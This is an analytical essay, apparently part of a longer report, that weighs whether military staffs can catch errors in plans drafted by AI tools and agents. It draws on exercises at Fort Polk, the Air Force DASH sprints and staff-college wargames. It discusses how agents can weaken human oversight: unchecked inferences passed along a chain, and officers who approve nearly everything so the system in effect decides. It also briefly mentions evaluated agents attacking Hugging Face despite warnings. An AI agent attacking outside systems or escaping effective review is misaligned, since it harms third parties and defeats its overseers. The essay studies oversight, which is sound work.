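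This arrangement worked, so redundancy does not always lead to shirking. But the carrier study is weaker evidence about military organisations in general. The original research covered parts of larger organisations, and *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations do not necessarily represent the rest of the ship, which also handles weapons, supplies and navigation. The Navy does not achieve the same standard everywhere either. According to APSF (2003), a US foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, the submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat partly because a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to.

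The carrier and the nuclear site differ in ways that matter for a staff. People on the flight deck watch the same landing from different positions while doing different jobs, so they are less likely to miss the same thing. They also find out within seconds whether an aircraft has landed safely, and they see many landings a day. A guard at a nuclear site may spend a career without facing an attack, and so never learn whether a second guard would notice one.

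A validator reading an agent's estimates has a job more like the guard's. Most drafts will be right, and a missed error may not show until the trucks reach the river. The section chiefs who caught errors in the 101st Airborne's exercise had an advantage over such a validator because each was checking a field they also worked in.

Because data about guards was lacking, Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage to compare forces of different sizes. A brigade could run a similar test in a planning exercise by planting the same ten errors in an agent's draft and having one, two and then three reviewers look for them, with a fresh group each time. It could then repeat the test with a second reviewer who has the engineers' report but has not seen the draft. The results would give the brigade its own estimates of q and β, which it can't get from studies of students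 or language models.

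## Full human staffs checking agent-drafted plans

Most of the experiments on second checkers used students, online volunteers or other software, so they may understate what a trained staff can do. In several trials in 2025 and 2026, military officers worked with plans that AI tools had drafted. These trials are the most direct evidence for A3, the premise that military checks detect the kinds of error agents make.

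### Three orders at Fort Polk

In April 2026, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a simulated war against a skilled opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade had spent the previous year building AI into its planning. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is the transcript of a press interview with the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell. Bell says the personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built their own bot from a language model and a library of doctrine and document formats.

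In the exercise that the three captains described for the Modern War Institute, the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, that left the battalions at least 46 hours to prepare.

When an order arrived from the division, an AI tool picked out the tasks, limits and deadlines. Officers checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted the mission analysis. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer spent 20 minutes talking through a defensive operation on a headset. The intelligence and fire support officers added details as he spoke. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format. Other tools drafted the timelines and the tables that show which unit does what and when.

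The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer developed the courses of action by hand. The staff also did not use AI for the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and how it should end. People chose the main effort, authorised fires, accepted risks and signed the orders.

Bell and the captains give different reasons for keeping courses of action away from AI. Bell told reporters that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The captains say this step depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. A better model might remove Bell's objection, and a brigade with no other objection could then give the step to AI.

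### The errors that the section chiefs caught

The captains list four kinds of error in the AI drafts. For each one, the table adds what a checker could have compared it with and what might have happened if the brigade had published it.

| Error | What would reveal it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | The list of units under the brigade's command | A task goes to the wrong unit, and the right one does not prepare |
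| Inverted phase lines | The map | Troops stop or advance in the wrong place |
| Invented control measure | The original order | Two units plan to coordinate at a place that does not exist |
| Travel time wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | A fresh calculation from distance and speed | Units fail to meet, or artillery fires at the wrong moment |

A phase line is a line on the map that commanders use to control how far and how fast troops move. Suppose a battalion has orders to stop at phase line Red, and the artillery may fire freely beyond phase line Blue, a kilometre further on. If the draft swaps the two names, the battalion will advance to Blue, and its own artillery will be free to shell the last kilometre of that advance.

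The captains credit "training and discipline, not luck", saying the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as validated. That is probably part of the explanation, but the chiefs also had the division's order to check the drafts against. The officers who joined the plans officer at the map had heard him explain the operation that same day, so a draft with the phase lines in the wrong order would contradict what they remembered.

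The Fort Polk account therefore supports both A3 and B1, the opposing premise that checks succeed because separate people do the work. The chiefs could compare the draft with a plan people had made. If an agent had also developed the course of action, the chiefs would have had to judge the plan from the draft alone.

A checklist could help catch all four errors. None is a false assumption about the enemy or an unworkable plan. Those mistakes are harder to spot, and the tools had fewer chances to make them because people developed the concept.

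The brigade's speed may have led to more checking later, because a unit that spends the saved hours on rehearsals gets another chance to find mistakes in the order. Bell says that a brigade typically publishes its defensive orders at about the time the enemy's scouts arrive, but that this time the battalions had theirs 72 hours ahead. They had time to build every planned obstacle, rehearse and then add more obstacles. A photograph by Veasley (2026) shows Bell at a combined arms rehearsal on April 15.

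The defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots, so a disastrous error is unlikely to have remained in that order. But smaller errors might not have shown in the outcome, and the brigade had also brought more than 500 drones, so it is weak evidence about the staff work.

### The errors that nobody counted

The captains report what kinds of error the chiefs caught, but not how many. Nobody planted errors in the drafts or searched the published orders for mistakes that had got through, so the share of errors the chiefs caught is unknown. There is also no count of the errors the same staff makes when it writes orders by hand. The captains say the AI tool made fewer mistakes than people do when extracting tasks from the division's order, but they give no figures.

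A unit can estimate how many errors it missed without planting any. Suppose two officers check the same draft separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second officer found 12 of the first officer's 20, or 60%, which suggests that the second officer's 15 are about 60% of all the errors. The draft would then contain about 25 errors. The two officers found 23, so they would have missed about two. This estimate assumes that the officers miss errors independently. If both relied on the same outdated map, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the estimate would be too low.

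The captains were also assessing their own unit, and one of them was its innovation officer. In their favour, they describe the tools' errors in detail and warn other brigades against adopting AI without controls.

The setting made checking easier than it would be in a war. The captains call it benign because the tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was trying to disrupt. The tools were also fairly new to the staff and the rotation was short, whereas the checks on missiles at Minot had loosened over years of uneventful work. The Fort Polk account therefore provides little evidence about A4, the premise that checks stay in place once agents are in use.

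The AI's work on drone reports probably received much less human checking. Over ten days, the brigade's drone sensors generated more than 25,000 reports, about one every 35 seconds, and Bell says AI processed all of them. People could not have read every report carefully. The errors the captains describe were in planning products, where a chief could compare the text with another source. If the intelligence bot had left out a report of artillery near a bridge, its summary could still have looked complete.

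### The captains' proposed rules

Besides named validators, the captains want version control and a "single source of truth", one current copy that everyone works from. At Minot, outdated slides had put the wrong missiles on the schedule. AI tools increase this risk because they can produce a new version of every table within minutes of a change.

The captains also tell units to assume that the connection will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. Bell had already trained his infantry similarly, with units doing their first live-fire runs without digital systems and adding them later. He told reporters that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it", as DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports. Planning by hand may also help a staff catch errors, because an officer who still works out travel times now and then is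 more likely to notice when an agent's figure is an hour off.

These rules are plausible, but the captains do not compare brigades that follow them with brigades that don't. So their account cannot show which rule matters most, or whether a named validator would catch more errors than a section chief who reads the draft anyway.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has measured the quality of AI plans more directly. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

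| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a series of actions that may involve air, sea, space and cyber forces | Recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action |
| People without the tools | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | No figures in the official account |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds; one tool about 70% valid | Under a minute; best tool 97% valid | No figures in the official account |

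The September 2025 sprint, the third in the series, produced the best result for AI. Seven software teams took part, six of them from companies, alongside US, Canadian and British personnel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. A plan counted towards the 97% or the 48% if it was "viable and tactically valid", but the article does not define those words or say who scored the plans. The organisers watched for hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, and saw none.

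The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage, for reasons that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship, and the organisers deliberately took participants beyond their normal training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of material beforehand. The participants then had an hour to solve the problems under pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them.

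The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% describes the human plans in general. A headquarters would need to know how the other tools did, because it can't be sure of buying the best one. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13, and each step had an independent 97% chance of being right, the whole plan would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

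Even so, the result is a serious point in favour of AI planning. Among uncorrected plans, 3% of those from the best tool were invalid, compared with 52% of those written by people. A commander with an hour to plan for unfamiliar problems might do better with the tool even if the staff caught none of its errors.

But the sprint did not test whether military staffs will catch agents' mistakes, because the software and the people were competing. It even gives some reason to doubt that they will, since people whose own plans are valid about half the time may not be good at recognising the few bad plans from a machine. Checking a plan can be easier than making one, but someone who knows little about electronic warfare will struggle with both.

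Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the programme's team, told Breaking Defense that the AI options in the July 2025 sprint were not necessarily viable and that their errors were subtle (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, his example is choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. To catch that error, an officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is. Claude does not say whether the battle managers noticed such errors as they worked or evaluators found them later.

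Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). In the same article, Ohlund says the software's error rate was similar to the humans'. Both can be true, because people also propose plans that don't work.

The number of options makes checking harder. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of the options for a problem were valid, about 90 would not be. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would only need to read the top few, but the ranking would then determine which plans a person checks.

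The third sprint does not show that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The tools therefore had fewer chances to repeat the mistake that Maj. Gen. Claude described.

There was another sprint in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured each trial with and without the companies' tools, and that good tools can free up an operator's attention. The Air Force therefore has data that could show whether people make fewer errors with the tools, but Henley does not give an error rate.

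### Wargames at the staff colleges

On November 12, 2025, 32 officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College played a war game of a Pacific campaign in two groups, with an AI agent judging the outcome of each turn. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that they completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. The nine turns are the total for both groups, so the gain per group may be smaller than the fivefold increase the article claims.

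The officers corrected the agent repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvos, and they stopped it from moving supply bases that nobody had ordered to move. In the sixth turn, though, the agent warned of a fuel shortage at a base before the officers planning supplies noticed it.

Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words of results, which the officers discussed for 60 to 90 seconds. That is too short for one person to read the text carefully, although a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes and the officers may have divided the reading or started before the discussion. Instructors and students involved in the exercise wrote the article, which gives no count of missed errors, so its figures are far better evidence of speed than of checking.

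In a second trial at the college, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, the agent judged that three friendly companies could hold more than five enemy companies in place and keep 75% of their combat power. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The agent had assumed that air support and artillery would be fully effective, while the officers had assumed, without saying so, that both would have little effect. When they reran the turn with their own assumption, the friendly force kept 55%.

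The officers conclude that the agent's logic was sound. The reruns show that the agent responded sensibly to different inputs, but they don't show that either figure is realistic. The challenge was still useful because it revealed an assumption the staff had not written down.

The same trial suggests that units may get worse results if they try to control agents with detailed instructions. When the staff described every friendly action in its prompt, the results consistently favoured friendly forces and people often had to intervene. A shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic results.

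### When the AI plans first

A wargame at the Army War College on July 18, 2025 went less well. Early in the game, a team of officers asked Donovan, an AI planning tool, for a solution. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it for 30 minutes before realising it would not work. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

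These officers eventually found the error, which counts in favour of A3. But the contrast with Fort Polk suggests it matters who plans first. At Fort Polk, people developed the concept and AI wrote it down, so a wrong draft conflicted with what they already believed. At the War College, the officers started from the AI's plan and had no plan of their own to compare it with. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model might have noticed the resource limits, but a team that starts from its plan could still be slow to find any mistakes in it.

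Officers may also turn to AI where they are least able to check it. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a few students had a language model. The students were more likely to use it outside their own specialty. One artillery officer was much keener on it when he had to plan supplies or information operations. In the final exercise, where more students worked in their own fields, they felt less need for it. The findings come from surveys and usage records and do not measure the quality of the plans. But if the pattern holds in a headquarters, the section chiefs at Fort Polk were better placed to catch errors than many officers who use AI would be, because they checked drafts in fields they knew.

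### Drafting and acting

The tools in these trials mostly produced text, rankings or simulated results for people to use. An officer at Fort Polk could find a wrong travel time in a draft, correct it and send the order. The mistake took only a few minutes to fix because the draft had not gone to anyone else.

An agent that can act might use the same wrong figure to tell a fuel convoy when to leave, then move the convoy's escort to match and report both changes to the division. By the time the logistics chief reads the report, someone will have to correct the figure and also find everyone who acted on it, including people who got it from another agent.

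Wilcox and Metcalf also note that their college's experiments found language models unreliable at calculation, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and that an agent relies on the same models for a whole string of tasks. The errors in travel times and phase lines at Fort Polk fit the first two weaknesses. Newer models may do better, but to get the protection that section chiefs provided at Fort Polk, a unit would still have to make the agent wait for their review before each action that affects someone else. If the agent takes hundreds of such actions a day, the chiefs will have far less time for each one than they had for each of the three orders.

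## Checks that disappear when agents do the staff's routine work

The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught errors in drafts of a plan that people had made together. Premises B1 and B2 are about what happens when agents do more of that shared work.

B1 holds that a staff's checks work because separate people do the work. However many people are on the staff, its sections can catch each other's errors only if they get their facts from different sources, need some of the same facts, and talk before the order goes out. If the engineers and the logistics planner both used the outdated map, they would agree on the wrong weight limit for the bridge. The engineers would also have no reason to mention the limit if they never learned that the fuel trucks would use the bridge.

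According to B2, agents take over the steps in which people used to notice errors. A planner who writes the fuel estimate has to find out about the bridge, probably by asking the engineers, while one who copies finished figures onto slides does not. B2 would be wrong if people caught nearly all errors in formal reviews, or if they kept talking to each other just as much after agents started writing their estimates.

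### How routine exchanges expose contradictions

Suppose the logistics planner calls the operations section to reserve the bridge from four to six in the morning, and the operations officer says that an artillery battery is crossing at five. Neither was checking the other's work, and the conflict came up only because both needed the bridge. While they sort it out, the operations officer asks why the fuel has to move so early. The planner answers that the fighting starts at seven, but the operations officer expects it to start at noon. A call about the bridge has now also exposed a more serious contradiction about when the fighting starts.

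A checklist could cover both problems, but someone would have to think of them first. A staff with seven sections has 21 pairs, and each pair shares different facts, so a list of everything they might disagree about would be very long. Routine requests cover part of that list because people ask about whatever they need that day.

These exchanges don't catch every error. If every section copied the same wrong start time from the division's order, no call between them would reveal it. Staffs don't usually record the mistakes they catch this way, so nobody knows how many there are. The evidence for B1 is mostly individual cases, such as the maintenance supervisor's objection at Minot. Her colleague still let the move go ahead, so even a well-founded objection may not stop an error.

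### Sound parts that do not fit together

Richard and colleagues describe several ways agents could weaken these exchanges. Their scenarios are illustrations derived from how agents function, not observed events.

In Richard and colleagues' planning scenario, the subagents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection could each produce a valid plan but assume different timelines or different positions for the same units. For example, the supply plan might have fuel reaching the ridge at noon while the strike plan starts the attack at eight. A tester checking each plan separately would find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Richard and colleagues write that the verification in staff exchanges "has been eliminated", since the orchestrator now does the coordinating.

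Software could replace some of these checks. A unit could require every subagent to enter its assumed start time and unit positions in fixed fields, which an ordinary program could then compare. The program would catch a conflict if one subagent assumed a start at eight and another at noon, but it would miss contradictions about anything without a field, such as whether a road is dry enough for heavy trucks.

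A unit could also put a checking agent at each handover. Richard and colleagues expect such checks to catch malformed or out-of-range content but miss errors that have the right form. A 40-ton limit for a bridge, for example, looks plausible whether or not the bridge can carry that much. They add that an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. Once three subagents have used the 40-ton limit, an officer may take the repetition as confirmation.

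In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a group of warships across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, without marking which is which. Suppose radar loses a ship at night and the agent infers from the ship's last course that it has returned to port. The officer who takes over in the morning sees only that the picture shows the ship in port. A person handing over the watch might make the same mistake, but the new officer could ask who had seen the ship.

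The agent's stored inferences also affect what it does next, but they do not prompt a new test because its software has not changed. One remedy is to label each item with its source when the agent stores it. According to Richard and colleagues, developers rarely do this.

In another of their scenarios, two staffs give a planning system the same inputs and get different plans. Neither staff has made a mistake. The plans differ because small early differences can grow from step to step. The time needed to produce a plan also varies.

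Two human staffs would also write different plans from the same order, and doctrine allows for that. But human planners can usually say what they assumed, so neighbouring brigades can find out where they differ. When two agents' plans differ, the cause may be different assessments of the enemy or only chance variation between runs. A staff could use this variation by running the agent several times and comparing the plans. If the fuel crosses the bridge in four plans and goes by ferry in the fifth, an officer has a reason to check the bridge.

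### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a full human staff with a very small one that used agents. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the second step of the MDMP, mostly by hand. Two others did the same with agents they built on Palantir's Vantage platform.

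The pair's main agent read the order, its annexes and the relevant doctrine. It wrote the running estimates and listed tasks, assumptions and risks. An intelligence agent read only the base order, the intelligence annex and intelligence doctrine. A combining agent turned their output into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, much as an executive officer might. A briefing agent then made the slides.

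The 14 students took about five hours. The article lists 4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal, which total 5.5 hours, so the five-hour figure may leave out the rehearsal. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products, with no separate time for checking. If everyone worked the whole time, the students used 70 or 77 person-hours and the pair used four, a reduction of about 94 or 95%.

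The agents' briefing scored 60% equivalence with the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams. A score of 100% would have meant an exact match, so an agent would gain points for repeating a student's mistake and lose points for improving on the students' work, even though the article describes the agents' problem and mission statements as clearer than the students'. The article does not say who did the scoring.

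If the score is an average across slides, the visual slides must have made up at least a third of the briefing to pull it down from 90% to 60%, even if they all scored zero. The intelligence agent described the terrain and the likely enemy positions accurately in words but could not draw them. Drawing also serves as a check, because an officer who draws a supply route on a map may discover that it crosses a river where there is no bridge. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer one might well draw the map, but then nobody on the staff would have had to trace the route.

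The agents' briefing also lacked risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The main agent was supposed to list risks, so the omission may have happened later in the chain. The briefing agent had no access to the order or its annexes and worked only from what the other agents had written, so it could not tell what they had left out. Any of the 14 students could have gone back to the order. There are also 91 possible pairs among 14 people who might compare notes, compared with a single pair when there are two people.

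Nobody counted the errors that either team caught. A more direct test of B2 would be to give both teams the same documents with a few contradictions between annexes, such as two different start times, and count how many reached the briefing.

An instructor and a student wrote the article, and they accept that an agent's well-organised output can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would bring out through debate. They say people should validate the output and treat it with the same scepticism as any staff recommendation. But the trial also tested whether agents could stand in for missing expertise, and they conclude that the intelligence agent could. A team that uses this agent because it has no intelligence officer also lacks the person best able to validate the agent's work.

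### Smaller staffs

Some claims about smaller staffs go well beyond the student trial. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. Her account relies on interviews with people involved in the project and a visit to one exercise. She gives no error rates for the comparison, which compares exercises with a war.

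Retired Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who ran Maven's development at the corps, has made a smaller claim. He said Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which was relaying The Economist. This figure is second-hand and concerns planning a whole operation rather than running one targeting cell, but it is a reason not to assume that other staffs could shrink a hundredfold.

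The important question for B2 is what the other 1,980 people did. Officials quoted by CSIS suggest that much of their work was moving data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Both men have an interest in showing that Maven was an improvement. If they are right, the software mostly replaced clerical work, and the loss of checks may be small. But the hours spent on each task don't show where people noticed errors. The person gathering the data may be the one who sees that two sources put the same target in different places.

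The people who remain may also have less time for each decision. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units will choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. In a cell of 20 people, with one person handling each target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds.

Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports, which are regular accounts of how a unit is doing, with a Maven application. An officer compiling a report by hand might call a company whose fuel figure looks odd. An application could encourage that call by flagging figures that have changed sharply since the last report, or make it less likely by filling in the form so smoothly that nobody looks at the figure.

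Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS and an Army reserve officer, wants the military to have smaller staffs, redesigned around agents. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, he argues that headquarters have grown to handle more information, and that adding people now brings diminishing returns and coordination problems. Large command posts are also easier for artillery, missiles and drones to find and hit, as Russian headquarters in Ukraine have shown. This vulnerability could justify a smaller staff even if it missed more errors, because it would be more likely to survive.

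Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, propose three designs. The last column of the table applies each of them to the bridge.

| Design | What people do | How someone might notice the wrong weight limit |
|---|---|---|
| Networked staff | A small team in each staff section reviews the work of that section's agent | The engineers' team sees the limit in the logistics agent's plan |
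| Relational staff | The commander or a small command group chooses between plans from competing clusters of agents | Two clusters use different limits, and the commander asks why |
| Adaptive staff | A small staff works with a planning agent, and other agents adjust its plans as conditions change | A staff member questions the limit when a revised plan comes back |

The networked staff keeps more of what B1 requires than the other staff designs, because people remain in each field, but Jensen and Strohmeyer note that human review could slow the flow of data. In the relational staff, each cluster of agents runs a whole planning cycle within seconds, and the result depends heavily on whether the commander has the experience to ask the right questions.

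Jensen and Strohmeyer favour the adaptive staff, but they have little evidence that it would plan better. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to assess the staff designs against Chinese military campaigns, and discussed the output in three workshops of about ten officers each. No staff used any of the designs to plan an operation. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", but Jensen's article in Defense One says that the adaptive staff outperformed the alternatives in each case. CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, discloses support from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. It also lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI, which makes the Donovan platform that the study used.

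They also concede much of the argument in B2. They write that if planning is worth more than the plan it produces, agents "put at risk the value gained through the painful planning process".

### Loss of skill and recovery from failure

Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who are "ready to assume control when networks degrade". In the student trial, mission analysis by hand took about 70 person-hours. A staff of two would need 35 hours for the same work, even if they could divide it perfectly and knew every field. The one-third/two-thirds rule would probably have required them to issue the order before then.

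The officers might also be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that points out possible growths. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

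The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have been falling for another reason. Some evidence also points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI achieved better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. That study was also retrospective and had only six doctors.

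The size of the drop does not carry over to a headquarters, where officers combine many kinds of information instead of looking for one kind of growth. But a similar loss is plausible. An officer who has stopped writing fuel estimates may no longer know which figures tend to be wrong. The Polish doctors had years of practice before the software arrived. New officers could be worse off, because they may never learn to write an estimate if they join a staff where agents write them all.

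Even people who keep their skills can struggle to take over when automation fails. Richard and colleagues summarise research by Onnasch, Endsley and others, which found that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from a failure. People who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what is going on before they can act. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available was often a better predictor of how well they took over than their experience.

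An officer who could write the order from scratch might still need hours to learn what the agents had assumed, which roads they had reserved and whom they had told. A brigade staff usually has more time than someone supervising a vehicle, but it loses that advantage if the commander has used the agents to shorten the planning.

### What to do with the time saved

Supporters of agents can answer that a staff should spend the saved time on checking, and the figures from the student trial suggest that there would be enough of it. The pair saved about 66 person-hours. Suppose the college had added four officers, from intelligence, engineering, logistics and fire support, and given them two hours to check the agents' work against their own sources and with each other. That would have added eight person-hours, for a total of 12, which is still only about a sixth of the labour that the human staff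 needed.

The brigade at Fort Polk did spend some of its saved time testing the plan, and Jensen expects officers to ask more "what if" questions because they no longer have to build slides. But plans for smaller and faster staffs use up the time that checking needs. If a force removes the 12 people, they can't check anything, and if it cuts planning to two hours, the staff have no time to check.

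To check the agent's draft, the extra officers would also need knowledge that isn't in it. War on the Rocks advises officers to work out the main questions themselves before they turn to AI, and warns that a staff that automates too much of its analysis can't explain how it reached its conclusions. Officers who follow this advice can compare the agent's draft with their own view of the problem. Working out the questions takes some time, but much less than writing the full estimate.

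Scheduled practice without AI is a reasonable answer to skill loss. The Decoder reports that experts who responded to the Polish study called for it, and the captains of the 101st Airborne want staffs to rehearse planning without their tools. A brigade might do one mission analysis by hand every few months, although nobody has established how often is enough. Such practice helps officers remember how to plan, but they can't learn from it what the agents have assumed in today's plan. A staff that has shrunk to a few people also can't practise the exchanges between sections, because some sections are now empty.

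One objection is that large staffs create errors as well as catch them. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with many inefficiencies and chances for error. The scheduling error at Minot also spread from one document to the next.

Suppose a staff copies 200 figures by hand through eight systems, with a 1% chance of getting each figure wrong at each of the seven transfers. About 14 figures would be wrong at the end. Software that copied them correctly would avoid those errors, so the staff would have to catch at least 14 other mistakes while copying to make up for their own. They are unlikely to catch that many while retyping figures, but the engineers and the logistics planner might find several in one conversation about the route.

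The case for using agents is therefore good for work that only moves information, and weaker for work in which two people have to agree on something. A commander who isn't sure which kind a task is could have officers write down every mistake they notice while doing it by hand, for a few weeks before an agent takes it over.

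## Formal authority: approval, waiver and responsibility

Armed forces give named people the formal power to decide. A commander can stop an action, for example by refusing to sign an order that sends fuel trucks across a bridge. The same commander can waive a check by issuing the order before engineers have confirmed the bridge's weight limit. If a truck then goes into the river, superiors can blame and punish whoever was responsible.

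Stopping an action prevents an error directly. A waiver removes a protection, usually to save time. Blame reduces errors only if expecting it makes people check more carefully. An officer with the power to stop an action can often waive checks too, but people who argue that clear authority makes armies safer are usually thinking of the power to stop.

### The case for commanding agents

At OpenAI, early warnings about the agents' message board did not stop the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A military staff has a clearer route for such a warning, because everyone knows whose consent an order needs. People also have a reason to take approval seriously, because the force can punish a subordinate who ignores a lawful order and remove an officer who signs without reading.

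Nichols wants to extend this system to agents by treating them as subordinates. A commander would give them tasks through the chain of command but keep responsibility for those tasks. When a person fails, the force can retrain, relieve or punish them. An agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols therefore holds the commander who fielded the agents fully responsible, even for tasks that one agent gave another and no human wrote.

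Nichols proposes year-long trials in which each unit has ten people and agents fill every other role. The ten would include a technical officer who certifies the models and a lawyer who sets limits before each mission. Orders would state in advance when to abort, and the unit would keep a record of model versions, orders, agent tasks and human interventions. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not extend the trials to lethal force.

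The record and the abort conditions are the strongest parts of this proposal. An inquiry could use the record to trace which agent assigned which task. An abort condition, much like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, lets an officer stop an agent without first working out what it is doing.

Making someone responsible for a risk reduces it only if that person then acts differently. Ten people can't read everything that dozens of agents do, so the commander would be responsible for many decisions that nobody on the staff had seen. Nichols also warns that agents running on the same model can fail together, so a commander could become responsible for many identical errors at once.

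### Whether accountability makes people check

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew in cockpits with computer displays, and varied how accountable they would be for their performance. The flight scenarios gave the pilots chances to make both omission and commission errors. The level of accountability made no significant difference to how well they did.

A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable causes pilots to check, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, and the researchers looked for the pattern only after the experiment.

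Putting a validator's name on a product is more like the accountability that the researchers imposed than the kind some pilots already felt. A commander can order this but can't order validators to feel accountable. A unit can also give validators the individual feedback that made Cymek's participants check more.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that were not there. A validator could likewise tell an inquiry, in good faith, that the engineers' report was open on the desk when it wasn't. To assign blame fairly, the force needs a record of which documents the validator opened. Even with that record, blame can be unfair if people did what the force had trained them to do, which was Hawley's objection to the proposed reprimand after the F-18 shootdown.

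### When approval becomes routine

Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system keeps reassigning tasks between units as their condition changes, while officers supervise. The system's speed determines how many changes each officer has to watch, however few officers there are. In heavy fighting, units lose vehicles and run out of ammunition more often, so the system proposes more changes and officers have less time for each. An officer who received 40 proposals an hour would have 90 seconds for each, but only 15 seconds if the rate rose to 240 an hour.

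Richard and colleagues argue that once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. Patriot crews who confirmed the wrong target in 2003 also had formal control of the launch.

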